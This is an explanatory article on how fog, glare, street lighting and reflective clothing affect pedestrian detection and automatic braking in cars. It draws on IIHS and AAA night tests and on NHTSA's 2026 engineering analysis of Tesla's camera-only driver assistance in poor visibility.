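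Suppose fog cuts the distance at which a detector finds a pedestrian from 90 metres to 40. At 48.3 km/h, the car can still stop in time on a dry road, with 14 metres to spare. On a wet road, it would need to start reacting almost 11 metres sooner or be travelling at about 42 km/h. Fog strength alone therefore can't show whether the car will stop in time, because the same fog is tolerable on the dry road and dangerous on the wet one.

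Most of the evidence from Vassilev and colleagues comes from a driving simulator. Fog and a low sun hurt detection most, and their effect grew with distance. Blocking part of the sign made the detectors disagree more, and performance dropped when bad weather and an obstruction occurred together. A test that varies one condition at a time, as Pettersen and Zhu's does, can't show the effect of such combinations.

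### Reflective clothing at night

Track tests avoid the problem of simulated weather and already measure difficulty in physical units. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, drives cars towards a pedestrian dummy at night and checks whether they brake automatically. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* describes an earlier round of tests at 12, 25 and 37 mph. With high beams, most cars with the second-best rating, "advanced", avoided a dummy crossing the road at 12 and 25 mph. At 37 mph, none of them avoided a dummy moving parallel to the road. With low beams, most of these cars had trouble even at the lower speeds. The lowest speed at which a car hits the dummy is a kind of first failure coefficient, in units that any driver understands.

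In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) changed the dummy's clothing and the street lighting instead. They tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester for IIHS. Each car approached at 25 mph while an adult dummy crossed in front of it, wearing either black or reflective clothing. The crossing had no street lighting or was lit to 10 lux or 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends.

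Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester avoided it in all but one. When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed down. The strips, which make a person easier for a human driver to see, either did not help these systems or made them perform worse.

The strips are a close physical equivalent of changing a small part of an image, since they cover little of the body. But nobody designed them to fool a detector, and they reflect headlights strongly, so they may change the camera's image in ways that printed patterns do not. The test also covers the whole braking system, so a car that doesn't slow may have failed to detect the dummy, or may have detected something and not braked. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate, or the detection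 software may be too brittle to handle variation in how pedestrians look at night.

Brighter street lighting didn't consistently help either, although better lighting from the car itself did. The amount of street lighting, like the strength of simulated snow, is therefore an unreliable measure of severity for these systems, because a car that fails at one level may do better at a level that should be harder.

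A standard test can miss such failures. The dummies in the ordinary IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025), and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night under those conditions. The consequences may be serious, because most fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in the dark. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) cites earlier research in which automatic braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads.

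Newer cars seem to be better at avoiding pedestrians at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that cars avoided the pedestrian in 60% of the motoring organisation AAA's night tests in 2025, compared with none in 2019. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cars but led to a complete loss of detection in others.

### Driver assistance in glare and fog

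A camera-based system doesn't have to detect people in every fog if it can recognise when conditions are too severe and warn the driver in time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, can do this. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024).

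On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla had begun updating the software that detects poor visibility and, according to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

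These findings are preliminary, and NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a defect. They also give little direct evidence about detecting people. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of them the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla also described gaps in its data that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting, so the number of crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

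NHTSA has since asked Tesla for measurements much like those that simulated tests lack. Its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, Tesla is to state it in terms such as visibility range or fog density. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, and how long after that it alerts the driver. Engineers could compare the detection distance at each density of fog with the car's stopping distance, and add the delays to the reaction time.

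Tesla's answer on detection distances was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight other questions, including the request for video and vehicle data from each crash.
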